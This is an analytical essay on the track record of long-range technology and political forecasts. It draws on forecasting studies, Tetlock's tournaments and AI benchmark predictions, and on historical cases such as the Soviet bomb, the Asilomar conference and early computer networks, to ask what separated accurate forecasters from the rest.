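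In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the 20th century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight scientific and technical experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, perhaps using "light pipes", and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

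About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to trends that were already visible in 1967. Computers were becoming more capable and cheaper, and they continued to do so for the rest of the century. Forecasters could predict computing well by extending that trend, but medicine and weapons had no trend as steady.

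Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They listed another 25 innovations as less likely, and said they would bet on these at even money, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of 5 to 1 imply a probability of

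5 / 6 ≈ 0.83,

so they must have thought that each of the main 100 had a better than 83% chance. Fewer than half arrived on time. Kahn and Wiener did deny that they were trying to predict the future, but a list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read in any other way.

An older study gives a similar overall rate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from those fifty years had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped little, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

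Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, reported on an earlier, technology-only project by Mullins's firm. They too found that numerical methods did better than judgement, and that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. Unlike Mullins, they found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Their sample included forecasts of less than ten years, which Mullins left out, so Mullins could have missed a decline in accuracy that happens mostly in the first decade.

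Mullins's data neither support nor refute another conclusion of Fye and colleagues, that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods for predicting when. Only about a third of the expert forecasts had come true at all, whether early or late, compared with about two-thirds of those based on numerical trends. That counts against the conclusion but doesn't refute it, because the expert figure again comes from the RAND panel.

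The most favorable result is for military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, asked experts to assess forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The average accuracy was 0.76. This is an average of ratings, and a forecast could presumably get a middling one, so it does not mean that 76% of the forecasts came true. Accuracy also differed greatly between information technologies and those with physical effects, so the average depends on how many of each the forecasters chose to discuss.

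Counting partial hits can greatly change a forecaster's score. In a small comparison of psychics and well-known experts, published by the Center for Inquiry (1997), 16% of the experts' predictions were hits, compared with 6% of the psychics'. Including partial hits raised the figures to 35% and 14%. Isaac Asimov, one of the experts, had no full or partial hits.

The rates differ partly because the studies measured different things. Mullins required an event to occur within a window of time, Albright's judges asked whether it had occurred by 2000, and Wise accepted predictions that were still coming true. The mix of subjects also affects the rates. A collection of mostly computer forecasts will have a higher success rate than one of mostly economic growth forecasts, even if the forecasters are equally skilled.

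### Muehlhauser's doubts

Muehlhauser looked for studies of long-range forecasting and commissioned one himself, but concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. His first reason is that the forecasts are vaguely worded. For example, the RAND panel predicted that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fits this description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

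A precise forecast can also be hard to check. In 1980 a report to the US president predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's team found United Nations figures only for 1990, 2014 and 2016, so they had to estimate the number for the years in between. They estimated that the world reached 400 in 2008, two years after the latest date they would have accepted, so a slightly different estimate could have made the forecast a success.

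The old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so it is usually impossible to check whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Success rates depend on how hard the questions were. In the 1980s, for example, anybody could have predicted that the world's population would still be above 4 billion ten years later. A fair test would compare the forecasters with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, or with a poll of educated people at the time. The old studies rarely allow either comparison.

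Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since they seem to have had no plan to check the forecasts in even the most prominent reports. And when one method does better than another, it's hard to say why, because nobody assigned the methods to forecasters at random. He advises against drawing any major conclusion from Mullins's study, though he thinks other researchers could rescore its forecasts.

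His objections are strongest against comparisons between methods or between kinds of forecaster. They do less to weaken the general finding that many confident long-range forecasts fail, since Mullins, Albright and Wise all reached it using different forecasts and different rules. Forecasting can still be useful with a success rate below half. For example, a forecaster who correctly predicted a third of the century's unlikely inventions would deserve a good deal of attention.

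### Tetlock's experts

The best answer to these objections is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock joined a committee on American-Soviet relations and noticed that eminent experts contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. According to *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019), he later collected predictions from 284 specialists in politics and economics, who averaged more than 12 years of experience. He published the main results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

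Tetlock gave each question a fixed set of answers, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. For example, a random guess about whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same would be right one time in three. He also asked the experts for probabilities, so he could measure their calibration.

Tetlock's experts did better than chance. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) corrects popular accounts, which often claim that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. But the experts struggled to beat experts from other fields, and simple extrapolation from how often such events had happened in the past. Their accuracy also fell as they looked further ahead, though "long-term" in the 2005 results mostly meant three to five years. Tetlock has written that accuracy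 declined toward chance five years out, but when Muehlhauser looked up the figures he found a smaller drop than he had expected.

Tetlock's next project was part of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. His team tracked its forecasters' accuracy and picked out the best, mostly generalists, whom it called superforecasters. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. The superforecasters were also about as accurate a year before closing as they were four months before, which suggests that their accuracy falls slowly as they forecast further ahead. But most of the forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, so the tournament can't show how superforecasters would do over decades.

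### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked some of his earlier experts for much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

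*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts by specialists and generalists using the area under the curve. This is roughly the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 for five-year forecasts and 0.97 for 25-year ones, while generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no clear advantage.

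The average 25-year forecasts for nuclear weapons show where the specialists gained.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Became a declared nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

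Both groups ranked the right three countries at the top. But the generalists gave Iraq almost the same probability as Pakistan, while the specialists separated the countries clearly. The political scientist Etel Solingen suggests that generalists assumed any threatened country able to build a bomb would eventually do so. President Kennedy reasoned similarly in 1963, when he projected 25 or more nuclear powers, but there were nine in 2023. Specialists may have given more weight to sanctions and domestic politics, which held many governments back.

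Another political scientist, Daniel Treisman, suggests that expertise helps most when a process follows patterns that aren't obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them. But borders change for many unrelated reasons, so someone who understands secession in Canada may know little about a war in central Africa.

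This is the best evidence that some people can forecast decades ahead, but it comes from only three countries that acquired the bomb. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, all within ten years of the 1997 forecasts. For the remaining years, forecasters only had to be right that no other country would acquire the bomb. Tetlock and colleagues also admit to small samples, a crude definition of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a schedule that gave people little time to think. They note that the specialists would have kept their lead if Iran had acquired the bomb, but not if the bomb had spread from one country to another in the Middle East.

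Even someone who judges the yearly risk correctly can go wrong over a long period. If a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Some of Tetlock's 1997 forecasts concern nuclear war within 100 years, so their final scores won't be known until 2097. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up over time.

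### The 2022 tournament and progress in AI

In a more recent tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters discussed threats to humanity and forecast the same related events (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

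The groups differed in accuracy on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
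| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. On the Olympiad question, the specialists gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the specialists' estimate by about 3.7 to 1. But all four questions depend on how fast the same kind of AI improved, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

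The specialists also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The median specialist forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So some of the specialists' success on AI may have come from a general optimism about technology, because AI was advancing unusually fast.

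Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had found similar errors in contests on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters' estimates were still too low. Specialists also did better in the 2022 tournament, but this is not enough to show that they always will. The 2026 review recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, partly to find out which kind of forecaster to trust.

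Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants still did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

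Forecasts that extend past trends can fail badly when progress suddenly speeds up. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, and many people expected meaningful progress to take years. In December 2024, the company's o3 model scored about 76%.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 near-term questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's mind much in four months of discussion. The next large group of questions can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general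 intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Inventions and their effects

Nearly all of these studies score whether an event happened or a number reached a certain level. Kahn and Wiener's list consists mainly of devices and techniques, many of Mullins's forecasts concern populations and economic output, and Tetlock's concern governments. Predicting what an invention will do to society is a different task, and none of these studies tests inventors on the effects of their own work.

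Wise comes closest to measuring how well people foresaw consequences, because he scored predictions about the effects of technology separately from predictions about the technology itself. The predictions about effects were significantly less accurate. This is to be expected, since an effect depends both on the technology working and on what millions of people do with it. But his sample ends in 1940 and covers only Americans, and no modern study has repeated the comparison.

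The programmer Dan Luu informally checked the records of well-known futurists and found that most did poorly. About 10% of Patrick Dixon's predictions were right, for example, although he did better than the other futurists on broad themes. People who worked in computing, including Bill Gates and the engineer Steve Yegge, did much better. However, Luu picked these practitioners from memory, so selection may explain much of the difference.

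The studies also don't count omissions, because they score only what people predicted. Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener full credit for foreseeing that businesses would use computers everywhere, and had no reason to ask which consequences of that change the two men had left out.

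## What separated accurate forecasters from the rest

Large samples of old forecasts show how often people are right, but seldom why one well-informed person does better than another. A better way to look for reasons is to compare people who faced the same question at about the same time, with similar evidence. The atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and the internet provide five such comparisons, so few that it is easier to rule out an explanation than to establish one.

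### Five comparisons

In 1945 the Franck committee thought a rival could overcome the American head start in three or four years, while General Groves told the Senate it would take 15 to 20. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years later. The same seven committee members made both technical and political claims, so their accuracy on the two can also be compared.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference treated an engineered gut bacterium as a possible danger to the public. Bernard Davis, the Harvard bacterial physiologist, thought such a bacterium would not spread, and later tests supported him.

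Louis Pouzin, who was building a French network, foresaw a fight between telephone carriers and the computer industry, which the ARPANET's designers hardly discussed. J. C. R. Licklider expected communication to be the main purpose of a network. Larry Roberts, who managed the ARPANET's design, wrote that messages were not an important reason to build one.

The table tests six explanations. An explanation fits if the better forecaster, or the better set of claims, had the advantage it describes.

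| Possible advantage | Franck committee and Groves | Franck committee's technical and political claims | Davis and the Asilomar organisers | Pouzin and the ARPANET designers | Licklider and Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on settled science | Partly fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | No difference |
| Relevant outside expertise | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Fits |
| Asking about consequences, with time to do so | No difference | No difference | No difference | Partly fits | Fits |
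| Less to lose from bad news | Partly fits | No difference | Does not fit | Does not fit | No difference |
| A broader question | No difference | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Early feedback | No difference | Fits | Fits | No difference | No difference |

Luck is a seventh explanation, and it needs a different test.

### Science and politics

If accuracy comes from settled science, claims about nature should do better than claims about how governments or the public will react. The Franck Report's claims follow this pattern. Five were mainly technical and covered uranium deposits, defence, breeding, denaturing and the date of a 20,000-ton bomb. Two were borne out, two partly so, and one was not. Another seven depended on how people would react. Three of those can't be scored, and of the other four only the forecast of an arms race was borne out. The remaining four claims mix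 the two kinds. The numbers are small, and someone else might sort the claims a little differently.

Davis also relied on settled science from outside molecular biology. In a January 1977 lecture printed in The Harvard Crimson, he argued that competition in the gut eliminates most new strains within days. He added that gut bacteria constantly meet DNA from the dying cells of the gut lining. Over millions of years they must have taken some of it up innumerable times, and if it had helped them survive, biologists would find stretches of mammalian DNA in *E. coli*, but they had found none. Davis expected molecular biologists to dismiss this as "mere hand-waving", because they were used to harder data. The organisers could not rule out that the bacteria would spread, but they had no comparable principle implying that they would.

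The Soviet bomb supports this explanation less than it seems to. The physicists reasoned from physics and came closer than Groves. But in September 1945 Groves had allowed the Soviets three years for the science, which was reasonable, and five for the industrial work. According to Gordin, the physicists' estimate was better because physics was the one part of the job that state terror could not speed up. Stalin shortened the industrial work, which the physicists had underestimated.

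The forecasts about computer networks don't fit the explanation, because Pouzin's and Licklider's best forecasts did not follow from the engineering. Pouzin's was about power, and he thought the technical choice between network designs might make little difference to the result. Licklider's was about what people want from one another.

### Outside expertise

Davis told his audience that epidemiology and evolution were "grossly underrepresented" in the debate, and he brought figures. Microbiologists had recorded about 6,000 laboratory infections, mostly respiratory. At Camp Detrick, the US Army's germ warfare laboratory, 25 years of work on the most contagious and virulent microbes known had produced 423 infections, and none had spread to anyone outside. The government's Communicable Disease Center had recorded 150 infections, one of which reached a relative. Together that is

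1 / (423 + 150) ≈ 0.2%.

About two dozen small outbreaks had occurred elsewhere, so spread was possible. All these figures concerned natural microbes, and an engineered one might have behaved differently, but they were still the best evidence available on how often laboratory infections spread to the public.

Davis also questioned the NIH's limit on how many test genes could survive outside the laboratory. He argued that a strain that can't multiply in the gut will soon disappear anyway, and that the important question was whether it first passed its plasmid to a hardier strain.

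He called his own credentials "modest", because he had left medical microbiology years earlier and kept up mostly by writing textbooks. So the organisers would have needed only somebody who knew that the neighbouring field had relevant records, not a leading expert.

Forecasters seem to have been more accurate on subjects close to their own training. The Franck committee was weakest on public opinion, which none of its seven scientists studied. Licklider, who was right about communication, was a psychologist, while Roberts was an engineer.

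Groves is the counterexample, because he consulted outsiders and still overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, he became more confident of his estimate as each industrialist testified. The industrialists knew how hard it was to build the necessary plants in America, but the answer also depended on what Stalin could force people to do, and nobody present was an expert on that.

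His information about uranium misled him in a similar way. In a letter to Robert Patterson on 3 December, Groves (1945) described the 97% that his trust's member countries controlled as a share of output "from presently producing countries". That figure covered mines already in operation, so he could not use it to judge what Soviet prospectors might find or how poor an ore they would be willing to mine.

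Forecasters could miss a danger even when experts on it worked nearby. The Met Lab had set up a health division in July 1942, and its scientists pressed hard for protection against radiation. Franck's committee worked in the same laboratory but left radiation injuries out of its report.

### Time to think about consequences

People may also miss consequences because they are too busy to look for them. The Met Lab, which became less busy, is the usual contrasting example. The Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab* describes how its work dwindled once the plutonium reactors at Hanford were running in late 1944. In February 1945 Groves restricted the lab to helping Hanford and Los Alamos and to limited research, because he had no authority to spend money on distant objectives. By March every division except health had lost at least a fifth of its staff.

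The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also draws this contrast with Los Alamos, which was rushing to finish the bomb. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, finds it remarkable that few people there asked whether to continue once Germany was close to defeat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the project, was an exception. Richard Feynman stayed, and near the end of his life he said with regret that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

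The Chicago discussions had begun before the cuts. John Simpson, a young physicist at the Met Lab, recalled that scientists there discussed the future of atomic energy from 1944. The younger ones held seminars despite an army order to meet only in twos and threes, and Simpson did not know that Franck and Szilard were already discussing the same questions. The immediate prompt was Arthur Compton's briefing on 2 June about the Interim Committee, which led to a flurry of activity, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*. Franck's committee dated its report only nine days later, so the report must have relied heavily on earlier thinking.

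Spare time was not essential, since Vannevar Bush and James Conant were running wartime research for the whole country when they warned Stimson of an arms race in September 1944. It was not enough either, as the omission of radiation shows. All of this concerns whether people considered the future at all, so it can't explain why Groves was wrong about the Soviet bomb, a question he had considered at length.

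Curiosity about consequences better explains who foresaw the effects of computer networks. Licklider and Robert Taylor wrote an essay about what networks would do for people, while Roberts was explaining why a research agency should pay for one. Pouzin asked who would control the networks, which the ARPANET's designers mostly did not. He was as busy building a network as they were, so his advantage was his interest in the question rather than more free time.

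Some scientists have the knowledge and opportunity to discuss a technology's consequences but prefer not to. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) tries to explain why Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, said nothing during the 1971 argument in Sicily about Paul Berg's experiment. Crick was preoccupied with a theory about chromosomes, and he knew he was bad at politics. After a lecture on biology and society in 1968, he had admitted to a friend that the way societies change left him in "almost a total state of confusion". Yet in the same year he wrote privately that biological weapons were still poor, but that he really worried somebody might invent a good one. This was a better warning than most that biologists published in the 1970s, but it had no effect because he kept it to himself.

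### Something to lose

People with a stake in a technology might be expected to play down its dangers, and Groves had such a stake. On 27 March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. According to his own record, quoted by Byers, Groves replied that flinching would make a complete mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. A month later he wrote in a memorandum to Stimson that if America kept its lead in atomic weapons, its future would be much safer and the chances of world peace greatly increased. Anyone who believed this had a reason to hope for a long monopoly.

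But predicting a short monopoly suited the Franck committee, because it made international control more urgent. The Met Lab's scientists were also arguing that the national interest required more research, while Groves was cutting their laboratory. Both sides' estimates suited them, and the committee's happened to be about right.

Arthur Compton's estimates of how long the American atomic monopoly would last seem to have changed with his purpose, though he may just have changed his mind. In 1946 he wanted a world police force armed with atomic bombs, and he urged haste because the monopoly was "short-lived". Two years later he thought it might last until 1970.

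Self-interest does not explain the mistaken forecast at Asilomar. The organisers belonged to the field that stood to lose most from restrictions, yet they overestimated the danger. The immunologist Niels Jerne, whom Berg invited to join them, had an obvious interest in concluding that the work was safe, because he wanted to put human antibody genes into a bacterium. He said in August 1974 that this would be "entirely harmless", and nothing researchers have learned since suggests he was wrong. Pouzin also had a stake, because he was promoting one of the two rival network designs, and he admitted his bias. A forecaster's interests are a good reason to check the argument, but poor evidence that the forecast is false.

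### What the question left out

A group that considers only what it can control is likely to miss other consequences. The Asilomar organisers openly limited their question. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) describes the purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with "potential biohazards". In his opening remarks, David Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but excluded that subject from the discussion.

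Some participants tried to bring the subject back in the final session, which Cobb describes from an earlier historian's account of the tapes. They repeatedly proposed saying that certain experiments were too dangerous to do at all. When asked why the plasmid group's statement on weapons was missing, Baltimore said the organisers had left it out deliberately. The participants disagreed over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. As a compromise, Berg then proposed saying that nobody should do certain experiments with the containment "available today". Only a few people objected to this wording, which left open whether researchers might do those experiments later with better containment.

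Narrowing the agenda did have an advantage. One of the four non-scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference brought many of its leaders back 25 years later. According to that participant's account in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), they agreed that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers limited the agenda to safety. That is plausible, since the participants had three and a half days and disagreed about nearly everything else.

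Members of the public were asking wider questions. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade of Wisconsin wrote to Berg about the moral, legal and political implications of genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how the American debate after 1975 moved from the ethics of altering human beings towards research regulation and the accidental release of dangerous microbes.

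Cobb suggests that Matthew Meselson of Harvard would have improved the discussion. Meselson had isolated the first restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA, and had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon biological weapons in 1969. Berg seems to have chosen most of the participants himself, and Cobb found no sign that he considered Meselson. Soon after the conference, Baltimore said at another meeting that a treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea, and an official from the US arms control agency phoned to tell him about the 1972 convention. Meselson could have told him about it earlier, since his campaigning had helped bring it about. But Richard Novick, another campaigner against biological weapons, did attend as a member of the plasmid group, and the conference still chose not to discuss the subject.

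Asking a broad question helps forecasters miss fewer consequences, but it doesn't make their answers more accurate. Davis asked a narrower question than the organisers did, whether an engineered bacterium would spread, and gave a more accurate answer. Franck's committee also made forecasts about war, diplomacy and public opinion, and these were its least accurate. Licklider and Taylor foresaw more consequences than Roberts but were also wrong more often, for instance about business travel.

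### Merton's five causes

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, lists five general causes of such failures. These three histories contain examples of most of them.

| Cause | What Merton meant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People lack the knowledge they would need | Franck's committee did not foresee missiles in submarines |
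| Error | People reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again | Network designers expected managers to be able to trace and remove troublemakers |
| Immediate interest | People want the intended result so much that they ignore later effects | ARPANET engineers put off security to get the network running |
| Basic values | People do what they think is right without considering where it leads | Computer scientists in 1972 opposed identifying senders because they believed in a right to anonymity |
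| Self-defeating prediction | A public forecast changes what people do | The shortage of internet addresses that engineers forecast for 1994 did not arrive that year |

Merton illustrated the last cause with Karl Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers to organise, and their unions slowed the process Marx had predicted. This cause explains why some forecasts fail, but it can't explain why others were never made, because people have to hear a forecast before they can act on it.

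The list helps rule out causes. Ignorance does not explain why Franck's committee left out radiation injuries, since physicists had written about them in 1940. The committee was thinking about a treaty, and the omission looks more like an error that Merton also described, in which people attend to one part of a problem and neglect the rest. Ignorance also does not explain why network designers left out advertising, which was already paying for American television. They may have assumed out of habit that users would pay for a network as they paid for telephone calls, or they may not have cared because the government was paying, but their papers don't show which.

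Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences are so broad that they are easy to assign afterwards but give little help in predicting what a particular group will miss. They also don't apply to biological weapons at Asilomar, because the organisers anticipated the weapons and chose not to discuss them.

### Early tests and working systems

If feedback makes people more accurate, forecasts should improve as tests and working systems produce evidence. This happened several times. Biologists' estimates of the risk from E. coli K-12 fell after volunteers swallowed it. John Nagle foresaw congestion on the internet because he had already seen it on his company's network. The engineers who forecast in 1994 when internet addresses would run out could extrapolate from years of growth.

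Forecasters of the Soviet bomb had almost no feedback before the first test in August 1949, and their forecasts did not improve in the two years before it. By contrast, the United States announced a few weeks in advance that China would hold its first test, which took place in October 1964. By then American satellites could photograph the test site.

Feedback also distinguishes the more accurate forecasts from the less accurate ones in some of the five comparisons. Davis had his records of laboratory infections. Franck's committee could base its physics on working reactors, but its only evidence about public opinion was polls about poison gas. Feedback does not distinguish the network forecasters. The ARPANET was running years before Pouzin's network, but its designers wrote little about who would control such systems. Roberts also had evidence about messages, because users of a shared computer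 at MIT had been able to send one another mail since 1965, but he did not conclude that people would use a larger network in the same way.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked at 20 possible cases of people acting against a threat a decade or more in advance, and found unexpected feedback in some of them. Rick Korzekwa conducted the survey to inform preparations for advanced AI, where he thought feedback might be scarce. He spent about half an hour on each case and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria: how early people acted, how severe the threat was, how new it was, how little it concerned other scientists, how complex a prediction the action needed, how specific the action was to the threat, and how little feedback there was.

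The weights add up to 44, of which earliness has 20 and lack of feedback has 10, so these two criteria make up

(20 + 10) / 44 ≈ 68%

of the score. Leo Szilard's work on the bomb, which Korzekwa included for comparison, scored 7.24, and none of the 20 cases beat it. The closest was Alexander Fleming's warning in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant bacteria, with 7.11. Asilomar, the other case included for comparison, scored 5.70.

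These differences mean little. One person made all the ratings, and his high estimate for a case was on average 80% above his low one. The score for antibiotic resistance also seems to rest on a mistake. The survey states that Fleming spoke more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistance to penicillin, but doctors were already reporting resistant staphylococci in the early 1940s. The scale gives 9.6 for acting 20 years ahead and 2.75 for no lead at all. If Fleming's warning received the higher figure, correcting it would lower the total by

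20 × (9.6 − 2.75) / 44 ≈ 3.1 points,

to about 4.0, well below Asilomar.

The survey also does not measure accuracy. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book forecasting mass famine, scored 5.99, above Asilomar, although Korzekwa calls its predictions highly dubious.

The finding about feedback doesn't depend on small differences in the scores. On the scale for lack of feedback, the cases averaged only 3.8, and none scored above 7. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. The Swiss, who planned to retreat to fortifications in the Alps if invaded, could see from other countries' wars which weapons worked. Half an hour is long enough to notice such evidence, but not to find out whether the people preparing used it well.

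### Collingridge's dilemma

Feedback often arrives too late to help much. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. He added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the usual reason, which is that a young technology is still changing and its effects become visible only when people use it on a large scale.

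In 1977, longer internet addresses would have needed a revised specification and changes to a few machines, but the evidence that anyone needed them was weak. By the 1990s the evidence was overwhelming, and the move to longer addresses has now taken more than thirty years.

Other cases do not fit this pattern. Scientists foresaw the nuclear arms race before the first test, but the attempt to prevent it failed because governments distrusted one another. Internet congestion became obvious only once the network was in daily use, yet a few lines of code largely fixed it. The NIH imposed strict controls on recombinant DNA research before it understood the risks well, and relaxed them as it learned more.

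Collingridge's dilemma has also drawn theoretical objections. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) argues that changes in how science and industry work have cast doubt on the dilemma's three assumptions, which concern time, knowledge and power. Genus and Stirling cite another critic, Kiran, who thinks the division into an early and a late stage is too simple. Kiran wants people from several disciplines to work on a technology's purpose while engineers are still designing it. The engineers who argued about address length in 1977 had something like this opportunity, and those who expected local networks to multiply lost the argument.

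Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep several options open. He distrusted projects with huge units and long lead times, such as nuclear power stations. He thought people could avoid the biggest mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even if they could not predict what a particular technology would do.

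The variable-length addresses that some engineers wanted in 1977 would have been a solution of this kind. The engineers could have adopted them without foreseeing billions of mobile phones, as long as they were willing to accept slower processing of every packet in case their estimate was too low.

He also noticed that some forecasts make themselves come true. Planners who expect demand for electricity to grow build more power stations, consumers adjust to the larger supply, and demand grows. The forecast then looks accurate, although a different plan might have led to much lower demand.

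### Luck and selection

If the accurate forecasters were just lucky, they should do no better on other questions, and their reasons should often be wrong. There are signs of both. In June 1945 Szilard signed the Franck Report, which estimated three or four years, but in October he told Congress six. The committee that correctly predicted the date of the Soviet bomb also expected breeding to supply the American stockpile, which it did not. Pouzin foresaw the struggle over networks, but he thought it would be between IBM and the telephone companies.

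In December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a former newspaper editor, wrote that Russia could "work out this atom science in perhaps two years". If he meant a bomb, his estimate was about 20 months too early, closer than Szilard's in October. By April 1946 he was saying the secret would last no more than five years.

With enough guesses, somebody is bound to be close. Suppose that ten people each pick a number at random between 2 and 20 years. The chance that one of them lands within a year of the true answer, four, is 2/18, or 1 in 9. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

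1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69.

The scientists' early estimates were closer together than random guesses would be, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But luck could easily explain why one scientist said four years and another said six.

Davis's record offers the strongest evidence of skill. Later research separately supported each of his connected claims: that the bacteria would compete poorly, that they would not spread, and that species already exchange DNA in nature. Among the inaccurate forecasters, Roberts seems the most likely to have been unlucky. He is in that group because of one remark about messages, and he also managed the design of the network that made email popular.

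Comparisons of forecasters rely on a selective sample. Cobb points out that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate over recombinant DNA, so nobody knows what they would have predicted. Sydney Brenner, one of the Asilomar organisers, recalled that fairly old people did most of the real discussion while the graduate students kept quiet. Even among those who spoke, the outcome affects who is remembered. If Jerne's bacterium had made people ill, his assurance that it was entirely harmless would probably be one of the best-known quotations from the debate.
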